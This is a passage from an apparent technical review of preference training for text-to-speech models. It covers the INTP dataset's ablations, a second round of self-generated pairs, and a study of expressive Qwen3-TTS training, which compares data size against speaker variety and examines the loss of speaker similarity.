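| CosyVoice 2 | 2.09 → 1.65 | 8.12 → 6.87 | 33.36 → 28.31 | 8.78 → 5.39 | 82.5 → 93.0 |
| Ints | 3.14 → 2.36 | 12.08 → 9.38 | 22.88 → 13.80 | 9.78 → 6.28 | 88.8 → 93.7 |

Every model improved on every kind of text, and the listeners' judgements agree with the recognisers' results. Speaker similarity stayed about the same except in F5-TTS, where it fell from 0.615 to 0.591.

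CosyVoice 2 and Ints had lower average error rates than the three source models, so INTP improved stronger models with speech from weaker ones, as delta learning did in text. One reason may be that weaker models are often better on a particular sentence. Zhang and colleagues compared four of the models in 10,000 cross-model pairs. They report that ARS, the weakest, beat CosyVoice 2 in 4.1% of all the pairs and lost to it in 11.9%, so ARS won about a quarter of the pairs between the two.

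Selection also makes the chosen utterances better than a weak model's average. And MaskGCT wasn't weaker on every kind of text, since it made fewer errors than CosyVoice 2 on code-switching even before training.

INTP pairs may also avoid the problem that human recordings caused, because both utterances in a pair are synthetic and CosyVoice 2 has to encode both with the same tokeniser. Each source model supplied both chosen and rejected utterances, which makes it harder for a model to lower the loss just by identifying an utterance's source.

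### Which parts of INTP mattered

To compare types of text, Zhang and colleagues trained ARS on each type separately. The table gives the WER (%) on each of the four kinds of test, and the average.

| Training pairs | Regular | Tongue twisters and repetition | Code-switching | Cross-lingual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.96 | 20.03 | 54.15 | 19.76 | 24.47 |
| Regular | 2.45 | 17.41 | 37.52 | 9.66 | 16.76 |
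| Repeated | 2.33 | 12.88 | 39.74 | 10.96 | 16.48 |
| Code-switching | 2.32 | 17.67 | 34.20 | 8.69 | 15.72 |
| Altered pronunciation | 2.21 | 17.76 | 35.99 | 8.24 | 16.05 |
| Altered punctuation | 2.46 | 17.35 | 42.73 | 10.94 | 18.37 |
| All of INTP | 2.32 | 12.83 | 36.91 | 9.57 | 15.41 |

Training on ordinary sentences alone produced 85% of the full dataset's average improvement. Matching the training texts to the test texts helped further. Training on repeated words gave the best results on texts with repetition and tongue twisters, and training on code-switching gave the best results on mixed-language sentences. The full dataset has about five times as many pairs as the code-switching part, but lowered the average by only another 0.31 points. Its main advantage is that a single model trained on it did reasonably well on every type of text.

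The source of the speech mattered less. ARS averaged 16.90% when trained on pairs from its own samples, 16.56% with F5-TTS pairs and 16.37% with MaskGCT pairs. Combining all three sets tripled the number of pairs but gave 16.24%, only slightly better than MaskGCT pairs alone. Pairs that combined samples from different models gave 16.74%.

Some of these differences are probably noise. Pairs within models gave a WER of 15.29% on tongue twisters and repetition, and pairs across models gave 15.42%, but the two together gave 12.83%. ARS's own pairs, a subset of the within-model pairs, gave 13.05%. Nothing about the data explains this pattern. Zhang and colleagues report only one result for each dataset, so a gap of a few tenths in the average isn't enough to choose between two datasets.

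The effect of the rejected utterances is much clearer, because the regular and altered sets share the same chosen ones. SFT on those chosen utterances lowered the average WER only to 22.32%. Adding rejected utterances and using DPO lowered it to 16.76% with ordinary bad samples, 16.05% with altered pronunciation and 18.37% with altered punctuation. However, altered pronunciation also gave the lowest speaker similarity of the three.

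Variety in language mattered little. In a further test with regular texts only, ARS trained on just the pairs that combined English texts with English voices, roughly a quarter of the regular pairs. Its average WER on the English tests fell from 20.84% to 14.19%, about the same as with all the regular pairs (14.26%). The English pairs also lowered the Chinese average from 28.61% to 21.42%, although Chinese pairs lowered it further, to 20.16%. Ints also improved in four languages that INTP doesn't contain. Its WER fell from 31.67% to 19.57% in Korean and from 54.53% to 42.12% in French, with smaller gains in Japanese and German. Much of what the models learned must therefore apply across languages, such as not skipping or repeating words.

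### A second round of pairs

After training Ints on INTP, Zhang and colleagues had the improved model generate its own pairs for a second round. They used only INTP's repeated and code-switching prompts, where mistakes were still common, and paired the best and worst of five samples as before.

The first round lowered the average WER from 11.97% to 7.96%, and the second lowered it to 7.10%. Results improved on all four kinds of test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the base model's ability limits the gains from further rounds. But the second round also used fewer prompts and only one source model, which could explain the smaller gain equally well.

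Tian and colleagues' second round, by contrast, undid their first round's gains in WER and speaker similarity.

The choice of prompts may explain the difference. Tian and colleagues again used ordinary audiobook sentences, on which their model already made few mistakes. They always paired the best samples with the worst, however small the difference, whereas INTP's rule drops a prompt if its samples differ by less than 6 points of WER. The second round was also the first in which Ints trained on its own speech, while Tian and colleagues' model had already trained on its own samples in round one.

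### More pairs or more voices?

Developers may also have to choose between many utterances from a few speakers and fewer utterances from many. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, faced this choice when they trained Qwen3-TTS to read expressively even if the reference clip sounds flat. (They are not the team that worked on laughter and sighs.)

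A language model wrote texts that called for emotion, non-verbal sounds, foreign words, difficult pronunciation, questions or complex sentences. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS read each text once, and Qwen3-TTS read it ten times. Gemini's speech was the chosen response and Qwen's the rejected one, provided that a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated Gemini's reading as better suited to the text.

The first dataset had 150,000 items and 30 speakers. For the second, Hu and colleagues transferred Gemini's readings to 500 speakers using voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording but aims to keep the words and delivery. Qwen3-TTS generated new rejected utterances in the same voices. After filtering by predicted quality, WER and speaker similarity, and another check by the judge, 20,000 pairs remained.

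The table gives scores on Emergent TTS-Eval, a benchmark of expressive speech, averaged over five speakers from training and five new ones. SIM scores are for English first, then Chinese.

| Training | Emotion | Emotion: known speakers, new speakers | Non-verbal sounds | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 32.1, 4.9 | 38.4 | 0.72, 0.77 |
| SFT, 150,000 items, 30 speakers | 59.5 | 82.7, 36.3 | 53.9 | 0.60, 0.71 |
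| DPO, 150,000 items, 30 speakers | 30.6 | 51.0, 10.1 | 43.3 | 0.66, 0.73 |
| DPO, 20,000 pairs, 500 speakers | 66.8 | 83.3, 50.3 | 57.6 | 0.55, 0.70 |

DPO did much better with the smaller dataset, especially on new speakers. Hu and colleagues point out, however, that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of speakers, because the dataset's size and construction also changed. Stricter filtering alone might have made a large difference.

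Survey statistics offer one way to see why more speakers could make up for fewer pairs. If n pairs include k from each speaker, and pairs from the same speaker have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average they contain as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. With an invented correlation of 0.05, 150,000 pairs from 30 speakers are worth about 600 independent ones. Taking 20,000 pairs from 100 speakers gives about 1,800, and taking them from 500 speakers gives about 6,800. Training a network is more complicated than estimating an average, but the same limit may apply in a looser form: new sentences from a familiar speaker can't show the model how a different voice should sound.

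Hu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing 100 and 500 speakers at 20,000 pairs each.

| Ability | 100 speakers | 500 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| Foreign words | 49.6 | 59.3 |
| Non-verbal sounds | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Complex pronunciation | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| Questions | 76.8 | 73.9 |
| Complex sentences | 57.1 | 60.2 |

Five of the six scores improved, but foreign words account for more than half of the total gain. The scores come from a single speaker similar to those in the training data, so they don't show whether more speakers help with new voices, where one would expect the largest benefit. One speaker can also be very unrepresentative. The untrained model scored 65.2 on emotion with this speaker but averaged 18.5 across the ten speakers in the main test.

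The more expressive speech also sounded less like the person in the reference clip. With 500 speakers, English speaker similarity fell from 0.72 to 0.55, and listeners' similarity rating fell from 4.00 to 3.80 out of 5. Their expressiveness rating rose from 3.40 to 3.70, but their naturalness rating fell from 4.15 to 3.85.

The pairs may have caused some of this drop in speaker similarity. The preferred utterances came from voice conversion, which rarely copies a voice perfectly, whereas Qwen3-TTS generated the rejected ones directly from the speaker's reference clip. If the rejected utterance often has the closer voice, the model can lower the DPO loss by moving its output away from the reference speaker's voice. Training without such pairs would test this. Hu and colleagues instead followed DPO with reinforcement learning that rewarded speaker similarity along with expressiveness, quality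 and accuracy, which brought English similarity back up to only 0.62.
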